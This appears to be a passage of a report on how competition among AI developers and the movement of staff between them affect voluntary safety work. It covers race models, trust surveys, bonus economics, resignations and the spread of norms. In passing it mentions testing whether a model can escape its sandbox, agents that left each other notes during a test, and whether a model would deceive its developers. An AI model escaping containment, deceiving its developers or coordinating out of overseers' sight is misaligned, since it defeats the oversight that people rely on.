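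Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, defended the change in Time's *Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety Pledge* (2026). He said that if the company stopped training models while competitors raced ahead, it wouldn't help anyone. Anthropic also argues that if careful developers stop, the least careful will set the pace, and the careful ones will lose their ability to do useful safety research.

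Critics reply that a promise to pause matters most when a developer has the most to lose by pausing, so an exception for close competition removes much of the promise's value. Chris Painter of METR told Time he was worried that, without fixed thresholds, danger could build up gradually without ever setting off an alarm.

Race models offer some support for both sides of the argument. In Gan's model, if one lab slows to the speed that would be best for all three, its rivals slow only part of the way, so the industry gets only part of the benefit of a common rule. This supports Kaplan. But Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that rivals should slow down if a firm can convincingly commit itself to caution, which is a reason to keep a pledge and make it harder to drop. For small changes in one lab's speed, the rivals in Gan's model slow down if the prize is large compared with what every surviving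 lab keeps, and speed up if it is small. Nobody has measured this for real AI developers.

Anthropic's new condition resembles one part of Fudenberg and Koh's cautious outcome, in which a firm that gets far enough ahead pauses until safety knowledge or its rival catches up. But in that outcome, firms that are level with each other also hold back, unless they are already far beyond what is safe. Anthropic no longer promises to hold back when it is level with its rivals.

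The change also made it harder for employees to object. Under the old policy, an engineer who thought the safeguards were inadequate could ask her managers to keep the company's promise. Now she may also have to show that the company has a significant lead over its competitors, and she probably knows much less about their unreleased models than about her employer's safeguards.

### Rivals outside, cooperation inside

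One argument for competition is that a firm whose staff don't help each other will lose to one whose staff do. Francois, Fujiwara and van Ypersele (2018), in *The origins of human prosociality*, connect this to cultural group selection, the theory that habits of cooperation spread because cooperative groups outcompete others. If the theory is right, people in more competitive industries should be more cooperative. They tested this with a survey that asked workers whether most people can be trusted, because previous studies had linked agreement to people's own trustworthiness.

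One piece of evidence comes from a 2004 survey of 614 American workers. Competition was measured as the share of an industry's sales that did not go to its 50 largest firms. Workers in industries where this share was 50 percentage points higher were about 10 percentage points more likely to say that people can be trusted, after adjusting for personal characteristics such as education. However, this could be because trusting people choose competitive industries.

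The researchers therefore used a change that workers had not chosen. From the mid-1970s, American states began, at different times, to let banks from other states operate within their borders. Credit became easier to get, and more new firms opened. Trust stayed flat for about three years after a state's reform and then began to rise. Francois and colleagues estimate in their manuscript that the share of people who trusted others grew by an average of 1.6 percentage points a year. That would be 16 points over a decade, which seems like a large effect to attribute to banking rules.

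The third survey followed 6,447 German workers, each interviewed in at least two of 2003, 2008 and 2013. About a quarter of the comparisons between a worker's interviews involved a change of industry. On average, workers became more trusting when they moved to a more competitive industry and less trusting when they moved to a less competitive one (p = 0.016). Trust hardly changed among those who stayed in the same industry. Workers whose trust had been rising were no more likely to move to a competitive industry, which makes it less likely that trust caused the move.

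These surveys measure trust, although a university press release, *Outside competition breeds more trust among coworkers* (2018), describes the findings as about "sharing, co-operation, and volunteering". The findings may also have little relevance to a race between AI developers. Only a few companies build the most advanced models, so the field would probably score close to zero on the researchers' measure of competition, however fierce the rivalry feels to the people in it.

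### Paying a group only if it matches a rival

The experiment by Francois and colleagues measures cooperation more directly. They invited people, mostly students, to a laboratory in Paris to play 19 rounds of a game, with a new partner each time. In every round, each player received €10 and decided how much to put into a pool shared with her partner. The researchers multiplied the pool by 1.5 and divided it equally, so a player got back only 75 cents for each euro she put in. She earned most by giving nothing, but both players earned more if both gave everything than if neither gave anything.

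In a second version, each pair also had a rival pair. A pair received its share of the pool only if it contributed at least as much as its rival.

| | No rival | With a rival pair |
|---|---|---|
| Median contribution at the start | About €2 | Just under €5 |
| Median contribution later on | Fell to well below €1 | Above €6 until the last round |
| Said afterwards that people can be trusted | 51% | 67% |

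Rivalry raised average contributions in the last ten rounds from about €2 to about €6, but it also changed the most profitable choice. Suppose the other three players each give €10. If the fourth does too, she gets €15. If she gives €9, her pair gives less than the rival pair, so she gets nothing from the pool and has only the €1 she kept. She may therefore give the full €10 out of ordinary self-interest or for fear of letting her partner down, and the game does not separate these motives.

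The rise in trust is harder to explain as self-interest, because players answered the question about trust after the game. Players who happened to meet generous partners became more trusting, and so did those who met generous rivals, even though a rival's generosity made it harder to win. Francois and colleagues conclude that players were learning how cooperative people are in general. If this carries over to AI developers, staff who see a rival company take safety seriously may become more willing to do so themselves.

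Competition had similar effects outside the laboratory. *Constructive Intergroup Competition as a Solution to the Free Rider Problem* (Erev, Bornstein and Galili, 1993) compared ways of paying teams of orange pickers. When teammates shared the pay equally, they picked about 30% less than when each was paid for her own picking. Competition between teams removed this loss. According to *Competition Builds Trust* (Francois, Fujiwara and van Ypersele, 2011), competition reduces free riding because firms with too many free riders are more likely to close, and competition makes this punishment harsher. The paper acknowledges that competition can also reduce individual effort, as the economist Klaus Schmidt showed in a separate model.

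Rivalry can turn people against outsiders as well. In *Competition Between Organizational Groups*, Goette, Huffman and colleagues (2012) studied trainee officers whom the Swiss army had randomly assigned to platoons. Without competition, the trainees mostly punished people who had failed to cooperate. When there were signs of competition between platoons, they punished outsiders more harshly, whether or not those outsiders had cooperated.

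The result in Paris was almost the opposite, as players there came to trust their rivals. The Paris players met a new, anonymous rival in each round, while the trainees lived and worked with their own platoon. AI staff are more like the trainees, because they know their colleagues well and most can name the company they want to beat. They may therefore dismiss a rival's safety warning as a sales tactic, or be reluctant to share a safety test that would help a competitor.

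### From cooperation to safety

A team that cooperates to win will do voluntary safety work only if safety helps it win or if a failure would hurt it. Suppose players in the Paris game could also put money into a separate pot that protected strangers but did not count in the comparison with the rival pair. Without a rival, moving €1 from the shared pool to the strangers' pot costs a player and her partner 75 cents each. With a rival, if the other three players each give €10 to the pool, the same move costs her and her partner €15 each. Her partner would be furious, and he would feel more let down the better the pair had cooperated until then.

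Suppose the comparison with the rival pair also counts money in the strangers' pot. A player could then give €1 to strangers without making her pair fall behind, and the pressure that had discouraged the gift would instead discourage her from keeping the money for herself. Competition makes people work harder at whatever their group needs to match its rival, as it did with the oranges.

AI developers are usually compared on their models' abilities, prices and release dates. An employee who stays late to fix a failing training run helps with all three, so her team will probably thank her. One who stays late to test whether the model can escape its sandbox may find a reason to delay the release. Competition encourages the first kind of voluntary work and may discourage the second, even though both employees would probably score similarly on a survey of helpfulness.

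This may reconcile the evidence for the two claims about competition. Competition could increase voluntary work overall while drawing effort away from safety, as a larger bonus for output did in the earlier illustration of pay. Nobody seems to have tested this at AI developers. A company could start by comparing how many unrequested safety tests its engineers run in the weeks after a rival's launch and in quieter weeks, although the two periods might differ in other ways too.

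### When safety pays

Drug companies also gain by reaching the market first, but they don't generally race to make their products less safe. According to *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), the most plausible explanation is that regulation, self-regulation, liability and market forces have made companies in established industries bear more of the cost of their safety failures. All four of these pressures are weaker for AI developers.

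Customers can reward the kinds of safety they notice. A business that lets an agent manage its files will soon find out if the agent deletes some, and may switch to another developer. It can't easily see whether the developer investigated agents that left each other notes during a test, and it might not care, because the risk usually falls on others. The break-in at Hugging Face harmed one of OpenAI's suppliers and apparently did not affect people who pay for ChatGPT.

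An engineer who volunteers to make a product more reliable can promise her manager happier customers. Some of the ethics staff Ali and colleagues interviewed relied on this argument, and it works for many useful safeguards. It is much less persuasive for a test of whether a model would deceive its developers, unless a large customer asks for the results before signing a contract. Banks and hospitals could have a lot of influence here because they buy enough to make demands and have to satisfy their own regulators.

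Regulators can protect a careful company from less careful rivals by requiring all of them to do the same safety work. Bueno de Mesquita told UChicago Harris that this may be one reason firms ask for regulation, since common rules reduce the pressure to sacrifice safety. If every developer has to run a test, an engineer who runs it thoroughly no longer puts her employer at a disadvantage. However, the rules only help if companies have enough reason to follow them. California's SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million per violation, which is very little compared with what a leading developer could lose by launching a month late.

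Safety rules may also fail to slow the race. In September 2026, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement on safety controls and audits. Gan argues that the audits could lower the risk but won't slow the labs, because each lab still gains as much as before by speeding up.

SB 53 requires large developers to follow their own published frameworks. This could lead companies to promise less if they expect the state to enforce their promises. Anthropic cited competition when it weakened its pledge less than two months after the law took effect, and there is no public evidence that the law influenced the decision.

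Researchers who want to work for a careful company can also reward safety, but only if they are willing to turn down a careless one.

An accident at one company can also hurt its rivals, which gives competitors a reason to help each other. After the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, American nuclear operators set up an institute to inspect one another's plants, because another accident anywhere could have turned the public against all of them. Cooperation was easier for them than it would be for AI developers, since most were local monopolies that didn't compete for customers. But a catastrophe at one AI developer would probably bring strict rules for all of them. An engineer who persuades her company to share a safety test with a competitor may therefore be protecting her own employer, although her manager might see only that it helps the competitor.

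## Movement of staff between AI developers

People who can build advanced AI change employers often, and they bring their habits and knowledge with them. For example, a company can learn how a rival tests its models by hiring an engineer who ran the tests. Expecting to leave may also affect how people work long before they go.

### Who stays and who leaves

SignalFire (2025), a venture capital firm that tracks the careers of more than 650 million professionals, found that Anthropic retained its staff better than other large AI developers did. It measured retention as the share of people who joined between 2021 and early 2023 who were still there two years later, according to TechRepublic's *Highest Staff Retention Rate of AI Giants is This Startup*. *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) reports newer figures from Zeki Data, a British company, on how many researchers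 and engineers join a developer for each one who leaves.

| Company | Still there after two years (SignalFire) | Joined for each one who left (Zeki) |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | 22 (2025) |
| Google DeepMind | 78% | About 2 (third quarter of 2026) |
| OpenAI | 67% | 5.7 (2025) |
| Meta | 64% | 3 (2025) |

Zeki's ratio depends on growth as well as loyalty. A company that hires 100 people and loses 10 has a ratio of 10, while one of the same size that hires 20 and loses 10 has a ratio of 2. Anthropic's research and engineering staff has grown by about 152% a year and DeepMind's by 27%, so Anthropic would have a higher ratio even if people left both at the same rate. But DeepMind's own ratio was about 12 in the spring of 2023, so its balance of hiring to departures has worsened since then.

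Many of those who leave other AI developers go to Anthropic. SignalFire found that engineers were eight times as likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic as the reverse, and nearly eleven times as likely to leave DeepMind for Anthropic as the reverse. It considered some of this unsurprising, because Anthropic was a fashionable start-up and DeepMind had a large, long-serving staff. According to Zeki, 25% of the researchers and engineers who left DeepMind in the year to August 2026 went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI. These figures cover technical staff in general, so they can't show whether people who do voluntary safety work are more likely to leave.

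### Pay offers and non-compete agreements

Money explains part of the movement. *OpenAI and DeepMind are losing engineers to Anthropic* (Nolan, 2025) reports that some top researchers at OpenAI could earn more than $10 million a year. OpenAI reportedly offered retention bonuses of more than $2 million and at least $20 million in extra shares to stop people from joining Safe Superintelligence, the company Ilya Sutskever founded after leaving OpenAI. In the summer of 2025, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, often made personal offers to researchers at rival labs. Anthropic's Dario Amodei refused to match these offers because he thought this would be unfair to equally talented engineers whom Meta had not approached, according to OODA Loop's *Anthropic's Quiet Edge in the AI Talent War*.

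California law makes it easy for employees to accept a rival's offer. A non-compete agreement forbids an employee to join a rival for some time after leaving. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta have their headquarters in California, which has refused to enforce almost all such agreements since 1872, with exceptions such as the sale of a business. DeepMind has its headquarters in London, and English courts will enforce a non-compete if they consider it reasonable. DeepMind reportedly holds some researchers to non-competes of six to twelve months, during which they receive their normal salary but have no work to do.

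California's ban on noncompete agreements lets engineers move between companies in the state, but trade secret law and confidentiality agreements still limit what they can take with them. More than 400 former Apple employees work at OpenAI, and Apple is suing OpenAI for allegedly using internal codenames to extract confidential information from job candidates, according to Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem*. An engineer who changes labs can keep her habit of running a particular kind of safety test, but she may have to write the test again.

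Prominent researchers continued to move between AI developers in the summer of 2026. Noam Shazeer, who had co-led Google's work on Gemini, went to OpenAI. John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize for the protein-prediction system AlphaFold, left DeepMind for Anthropic. Lilian Weng, a co-founder of Thinking Machines, said she was leaving for her health and to find a narrower role. The Information reported that within days she had decided to return to OpenAI and work on recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build better AI. Meta quickly lost several of the researchers it had spent heavily to recruit.

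A source told Axios that Amodei has expressed concern about new staff joining Anthropic for the money rather than the mission. One unnamed source is weak evidence, but the concern makes sense. Accepting a job at a company that pays less than its rivals is some evidence of believing in its mission. That evidence weakens as the company's shares become more valuable, and Anthropic is planning a stock market listing.

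Researchers also move for computing power, influence over what a company builds and the freedom to pursue a preferred technical approach, according to Axios. DeepMind staff told Nolan about sinking morale and frustration with Google's place in the AI race. In 2025 the Financial Times reported that DeepMind had introduced a six-month embargo on some papers and made it harder to publish work that could expose weaknesses in its products. A researcher who had found such a weakness might well look for another employer, regardless of pay.

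### How competition for talent encourages bonuses

Competition for talent can also change how people work after they join. In *Bonus Culture*, Bénabou and Tirole (2016) argue that it leads firms to rely more on performance pay, which draws effort away from long-term investment, risk management and cooperation. The earlier pay example, where safety work was s = m/a, assumed that an employer chose the reward for output freely, but on their argument competition might force the employer to choose a large one.

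Their model combines the multitasking problem with a second one, which is that an employer can't tell how talented an employee is. The following numbers are invented, but they fit the model. An engineer chooses her effort on measured output, x, and her safety work, s, to maximise

5.5·s + a·(t + x) + z − (s² + x² + s·x)/2

Here 5.5 is her personal motive for safety, a is her bonus per unit of output and z is her fixed pay. Her talent, t, is either 0 or 3 and adds directly to her output. The last term is the burden of effort, which includes s·x because each task makes the other more tiring. Raising her bonus from 5 to 8 cuts her safety work from 4 units to 2.

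Suppose a unit of output and a unit of safety work are each worth 10 to any employer, and competition is so strong that employers make no profit. The bonus that is best for employers and staff together is then 5.

| Engineer | Bonus per unit | Fixed pay | Output | Safety work | Total pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less talented | 5 | 55 | 3 | 4 | 70 |
| Talented, if employers could recognise talent | 5 | 70 | 6 | 4 | 100 |
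| Talented, when they can't | 8 | 40 | 10 | 2 | 120 |

An employer that could recognise talent would give talented engineers 15 more in fixed pay. If it can't, less talented engineers would ask for the same contract, and it would lose 15 on each of them, so it offers a contract with lower fixed pay and a larger bonus. A talented engineer likes this contract because she earns the bonus on more output. A less talented one would have to work much harder to make up for the lower fixed pay, and 8 is the smallest bonus at which she turns the contract down.

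The talented engineer earns more than she would if employers could recognise her, but the extra effort leaves her worse off. She also does half as much safety work. No employer can fix this alone by returning to a bonus of 5, because it would either attract people it overpays or lose its best staff. This outcome requires talented people to be a minority, and if they are too common, the model has no stable outcome.

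An employer with no rivals makes the opposite mistake and sets the bonus in its ordinary contract too low. It does this to avoid overpaying talented staff, who could take that contract and collect the bonus on their higher output. If a quarter of the engineers are talented, it pays the others a bonus of 4.25, and they do 4.5 units of safety work. Bénabou and Tirole find that as moving between firms becomes easier, society first gains and then loses. Fierce competition does even more harm if the neglected work also protects outsiders, as safety work does.

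The model probably fits ordinary engineers better than stars such as John Jumper, whose talent was clear without a bonus scheme. Retention bonuses reward staying, and shares reward the success of the whole company, so neither quite matches the payment for individual output that the model describes. AI developers publish too little about bonuses for anyone to check whether competition has made bonuses larger.

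Competition for staff can also change what a firm does. Bénabou and Tirole quote the economist Mihir Desai's account of how investment banks lost their best people to hedge funds and private equity, and responded partly by doing more of the same risky trading themselves. Such trading grew from less than 20% of major banks' revenue in 1998 to 45% in 2006. An AI developer might similarly keep a star researcher by giving her a large share of its chips for the research she prefers, which would leave fewer for safety teams.

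In the model, a legal cap on bonuses solves the problem if it is set at the best level, which is 5 here. But firms might switch to inducements that are harder for a regulator to cap, such as easier terms for quitting. Bénabou and Tirole show that a cap can then make matters worse. Amodei's refusal to match Meta's offers was a voluntary limit on pay at one company. He said that employees were staying anyway, perhaps because they valued something that Meta couldn't offer.

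### Staff who expect to leave

An employee who plans to leave soon won't be there when colleagues return her favours. Joireman, Daniels and colleagues (2006), in *Organizational Citizenship Behaviors as a Function of Empathy, Consideration of Future Consequences*, tested whether this makes people less willing to do more than their job requires. They asked 109 MBA students to deal with nine items in the in-tray of a busy sales director. For each item, students rated how likely they were to neglect the task, do what the company would expect, or do more. The researchers told some students, chosen at random, that they had accepted another job for family reasons and would move in three months. They told the other students nothing about leaving.

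The students who were leaving rated their likelihood of doing more than expected at 4.23 on average on a scale from 1 to 7, compared with 4.50 for the others. The difference is about a third of a standard deviation and could be due to chance (p = 0.09). The effect was clearer among students who usually think hard about the future consequences of their actions, who were significantly less likely to do extra work if they were leaving. When students had to pick one option for each item, leaving made a difference to those with little empathy but hardly any to those with a lot.

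The study asked students to imagine a job, so it is weak evidence about engineers with real careers. It also concerned work that helps a company, whereas safety work can also protect the public. A dangerous OpenAI model could still harm an engineer who leaves for Anthropic. If she does safety work for the public's sake, she has almost as much reason to do it in her last month at OpenAI as in her first. The result for empathetic students fits this but was only marginally significant.

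Expecting to leave soon might discourage some kinds of voluntary safety work and encourage others. Someone leaving in three months has little reason to spend two of them building a monitoring tool. But she also has less to fear from her manager, so she might tell him that his launch plan is reckless. Researchers who study this should ask about tools and objections separately, because the two effects could offset each other in an average.

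Staff at AI developers may think short-term even if they like their employer. Axios reports that some researchers expect their expertise to lose value as AI automates more of their work, and believe they have only a short time to earn a premium for it. An engineer who thinks her skills will be obsolete in two years may concentrate on whatever earns the most before then.

Voluntary work is also easy to lose when the person doing it leaves. A manager will normally find someone to take over assigned duties. But if an engineer checked the logs every Friday because she thought it wise, the task isn't in anyone's job description, and her team may not notice that the checks have stopped. A developer could reduce this loss by asking everyone who leaves what unassigned work they did.

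### Leaving, complaining and threatening to leave

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman wrote that people can respond to an organisation's decline by leaving, which he called exit, or by staying and complaining, which he called voice. The possibility of exit makes voice more effective, because managers listen more carefully to people they could lose. But those who care most about quality are often the first to leave, and the organisation loses its best critics. Hirschman's example was the Nigerian railways, which stayed bad partly because their most demanding customers had switched to lorries and no longer complained.

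AI researchers are in an unusually strong position to threaten to leave. Brookings' *Researchers United*, a commentary by an investor in AI companies, attributes this power to their scarcity. One technologist told its author that perhaps 100 people in the world knew how to make a state-of-the-art model, although that number has grown. Employees can use this power to influence what a company builds and how it tests its models. The commentary also proposes that they lobby for a representative on the board, or for works councils like those in some other countries. But it concedes that a single employee probably can't stop a release, because executives control the budgets.

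OpenAI's counteroffers give a rough idea of how much one employee's threat to resign is worth. If the company will pay $22 million to keep a researcher, it should also be willing to spend up to $22 million to repair a safeguard that she would otherwise resign over. If her managers think there is only a 10% chance that she means it, that amount falls to $2.2 million. In the earlier example, delaying a launch reduced a company's value by $5 billion, more than the combined value of 200 such researchers. One valued employee can probably win a repair or some computing time, but it takes a large group to delay a launch.

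After OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, nearly all of the company's staff threatened to leave, and he was back within days. The staff used their leverage to bring back a chief executive rather than to obtain a safeguard. Helen Toner, one of the directors who had removed him, later said that he had given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes "on multiple occasions" (Lazzaro, 2024, *AI companies are competing for talent with more than pay packages*). Two directors who joined afterwards said they had found him "highly forthcoming".

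Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September 2026. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a model. In a post that drew more than 125 million views, he wrote that neither company was "acting responsibly", according to Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'*. Anthropic's shares begin to vest after six months, and he left after four, so he had none. This made him more credible, because he could not gain from promoting the company.

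Coxon told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat competitors, but warned that a company under pressure to race would have to cut corners. According to International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits*, he said he had at first decided only to leave, thinking "I can't be part of this anymore". Speaking publicly was therefore a clearer case of voluntary safety work than leaving.

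Coxon's resignation removed a critic from Anthropic, as Hirschman would have predicted, but it also seems to have made it easier for others to complain without resigning. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied publicly that Coxon was right and that he personally put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10%. He said Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. The Irish Times reported that safety researchers and other staff at OpenAI and Google DeepMind also spoke up that week.

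Another resignation like Coxon's might not have the same effect, because such resignations are unlikely to keep drawing 125 million views. The effect inside the company also depends on who leaves. Coxon worked on making models more capable, so Anthropic may have lost a little speed when he left. If Hubinger resigned, Anthropic would lose the leader of its alignment work.

Employees who stay at an AI developer do have leverage, as Pamela Mishkin of the Coalition of Concerned AI Staff said. An employee who stays can see what her company is doing, object before a decision and threaten to leave more than once. If she goes, somebody less worried may take her place. Hirschman argued that nobody can fully leave an organisation whose failures harm everyone. A parent who moves a child to a private school still lives among people the public school educated badly. Similarly, an engineer who quits an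 AI developer still lives with the models it releases.

But staying is also comfortable, and an employee with unvested shares has a reason to find these arguments convincing. Hirschman warned that a government or company can tame its dissenters by making them official critics, so that people expect their objections and don't act on them. The argument for staying could also justify staying indefinitely, since a more dangerous company arguably needs responsible staff even more. As a safeguard, an employee could write down in advance what would make her resign and give the list to a friend outside the company. She could also show it to her manager if she wanted to use it as a threat.

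### Where safety-minded staff gather

Movement between companies also sorts staff, so that people with similar values gather in the same firms. Anthropic itself came out of this sorting, because its founders left OpenAI partly over concerns about safety. Jan Leike also resigned from OpenAI and took nearly the same job at Anthropic. Lazzaro suggested that a demonstrated commitment to safety might be becoming important in the competition for talent, with Anthropic benefiting most.

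It is hard to say how much of Anthropic's appeal comes from safety. Employees also praised the autonomy and flexible working it offers, according to SignalFire, and software developers like its models. Anthropic's high share of signatures on the July 2026 letter is consistent with safety-minded people choosing to work there, but its leaders' endorsement of the letter may also have encouraged employees to sign. A survey of new recruits about which other offers they turned down, and why, would be better evidence.

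If safety-minded staff do gather in one company, the companies they leave become less careful. Suppose two developers each have a serious flaw in their next model, and each safety-minded engineer has an independent 20% chance of spotting the flaw in her own company's model. With ten such engineers at each company, the chance that both flaws are found is about 80%. If eight of them move from the second company to the first, that chance falls to about 35%. The first company gains little, because its ten engineers were already very likely to spot its flaw, while the second now has only two engineers looking for its own.

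The example assumes that a company repairs any flaw that somebody spots. If managers ignore two worried engineers but listen to eighteen, concentrating worried engineers at one company looks better, because one careful company may be better than two careless ones. A careful company can also show rivals and regulators that a safeguard is practical. Sorting is therefore most harmful for work that one person can do alone, such as rechecking a result, and may help with work that needs a group, such as delaying a launch.

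Rapid growth can dilute a careful culture even if nobody leaves. At a growth rate of 152% a year, about 60% of Anthropic's researchers and engineers would have been there for less than a year. Most new hires probably don't come from the AI safety community. The Pragmatic Engineer found that Anthropic hires most often from Google, including DeepMind, followed by Meta, Stripe, Microsoft and Amazon. SignalFire (2026) reports that the mix of staff at the leading labs increasingly resembles that of large technology companies. Brookings suggests that employees who care about risk should share their beliefs with new recruits, who may admire their employer more and be more reluctant to ask critical questions.

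Some people leave to start their own companies. In August 2026, Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, and three senior colleagues left to found the start-up Discovery Loop. Brookings welcomes departures like those that produced Anthropic, because a new company can show that a more careful approach is viable and put pressure on the old one. But in Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' race model, an additional competitor can make everyone hurry, which suggests that a founder who leaves for the sake of safety has to do enough good to outweigh that effect.

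### When a safety norm can spread

People who change jobs can also bring norms (shared expectations about how to behave) with them. If an engineer joins a careless lab and keeps running tests that nobody requested, her new colleagues may copy her, or she may stop. We can use theories of cultural evolution to think about which is more likely.

Bell, Richerson and McElreath (2009) argue in *Culture rather than genes provides greater scope* that competition between large groups is a more plausible explanation for human cooperation if people learned to cooperate from those around them than if they inherited it genetically, because neighbouring groups differ more in culture than in genes. The argument uses the Price equation, which separates change within groups from change between them.

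Within a group, people who follow a costly norm do worse than those who ignore it, so the norm declines. Between groups, those with more followers do better, so the norm spreads. Let c be what a follower loses compared with a colleague who ignores the norm. Let B be how much better off a group is when everyone follows it than when nobody does, after subtracting what it costs them. F is the share of all variation in behaviour that lies between groups, and 1 − F is the share within them. The norm spreads if B·F is greater than c·(1 − F), or

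B/c > (1 − F)/F

As an example, three equally large companies might have 80%, 50% and 20% of their engineers rechecking doubtful results, which is half of the engineers overall. The variance between the companies is 0.06 and the total variance is 0.25, so F, the ratio of the two, is 0.24. The norm of rechecking can spread if the group's benefit is more than about 3.2 times what the individual loses by following it. Staff might then move between the companies until the shares are 65%, 50% and 35%.

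| Engineers who recheck results | F | Benefit must exceed cost by a factor of |
|---|---|---|
| 80%, 50% and 20% | 0.24 | 3.2 |
| 65%, 50% and 35% | 0.06 | 15.7 |

The same number of engineers recheck their results as before, but the norm of rechecking now spreads only if its benefit is about five times as large. When companies are nearly alike, the most careful one has little advantage over the others to offset what its careful staff lose.

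Movement of staff makes companies more alike only if people keep their old habits when they move. If newcomers adopt the habits of the company they join, the companies will stay as different as before, however often staff move. *Prosociality in large human groups more* (Bownds, 2009) relays a similar point about societies, where successful groups can absorb the members of failed ones and teach them new customs. An AI developer that wants to protect a careful culture should therefore pay attention to a recruit's first months, when she is learning what her colleagues expect. Sorting makes companies differ more, so it lowers the threshold.

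The model fits AI developers only loosely. It describes norms that spread, usually over many generations, because successful groups grow or other groups copy them. There are only a few leading labs, and they have competed for only a few years. Managers can also change a norm within a week by making it a rule. The model considers only norms that benefit the group, but much safety work benefits outsiders. If a safety norm slows a company down and brings it no customers, B is negative and the norm can't spread this way, whatever the value of F.

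*Why cultural distance can promote* describes this kind of altruism as an extreme test because it sets individual and group interests directly against each other. Some safety work requires less sacrifice. An engineer who rechecks a result may also save herself an embarrassing correction, and a norm can survive without competition between groups if it doesn't disadvantage the people who follow it.

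A catastrophe at any one company could harm everyone, so the public may also care less about whether a norm spreads than about how careful the least careful company is. In the example, mixing raised the share of engineers at the least careful company who recheck results from 20% to 35%. An engineer who moves from a careful lab to a careless one may therefore do more good than one who moves the other way, as long as she keeps her habits and somebody there listens to her.
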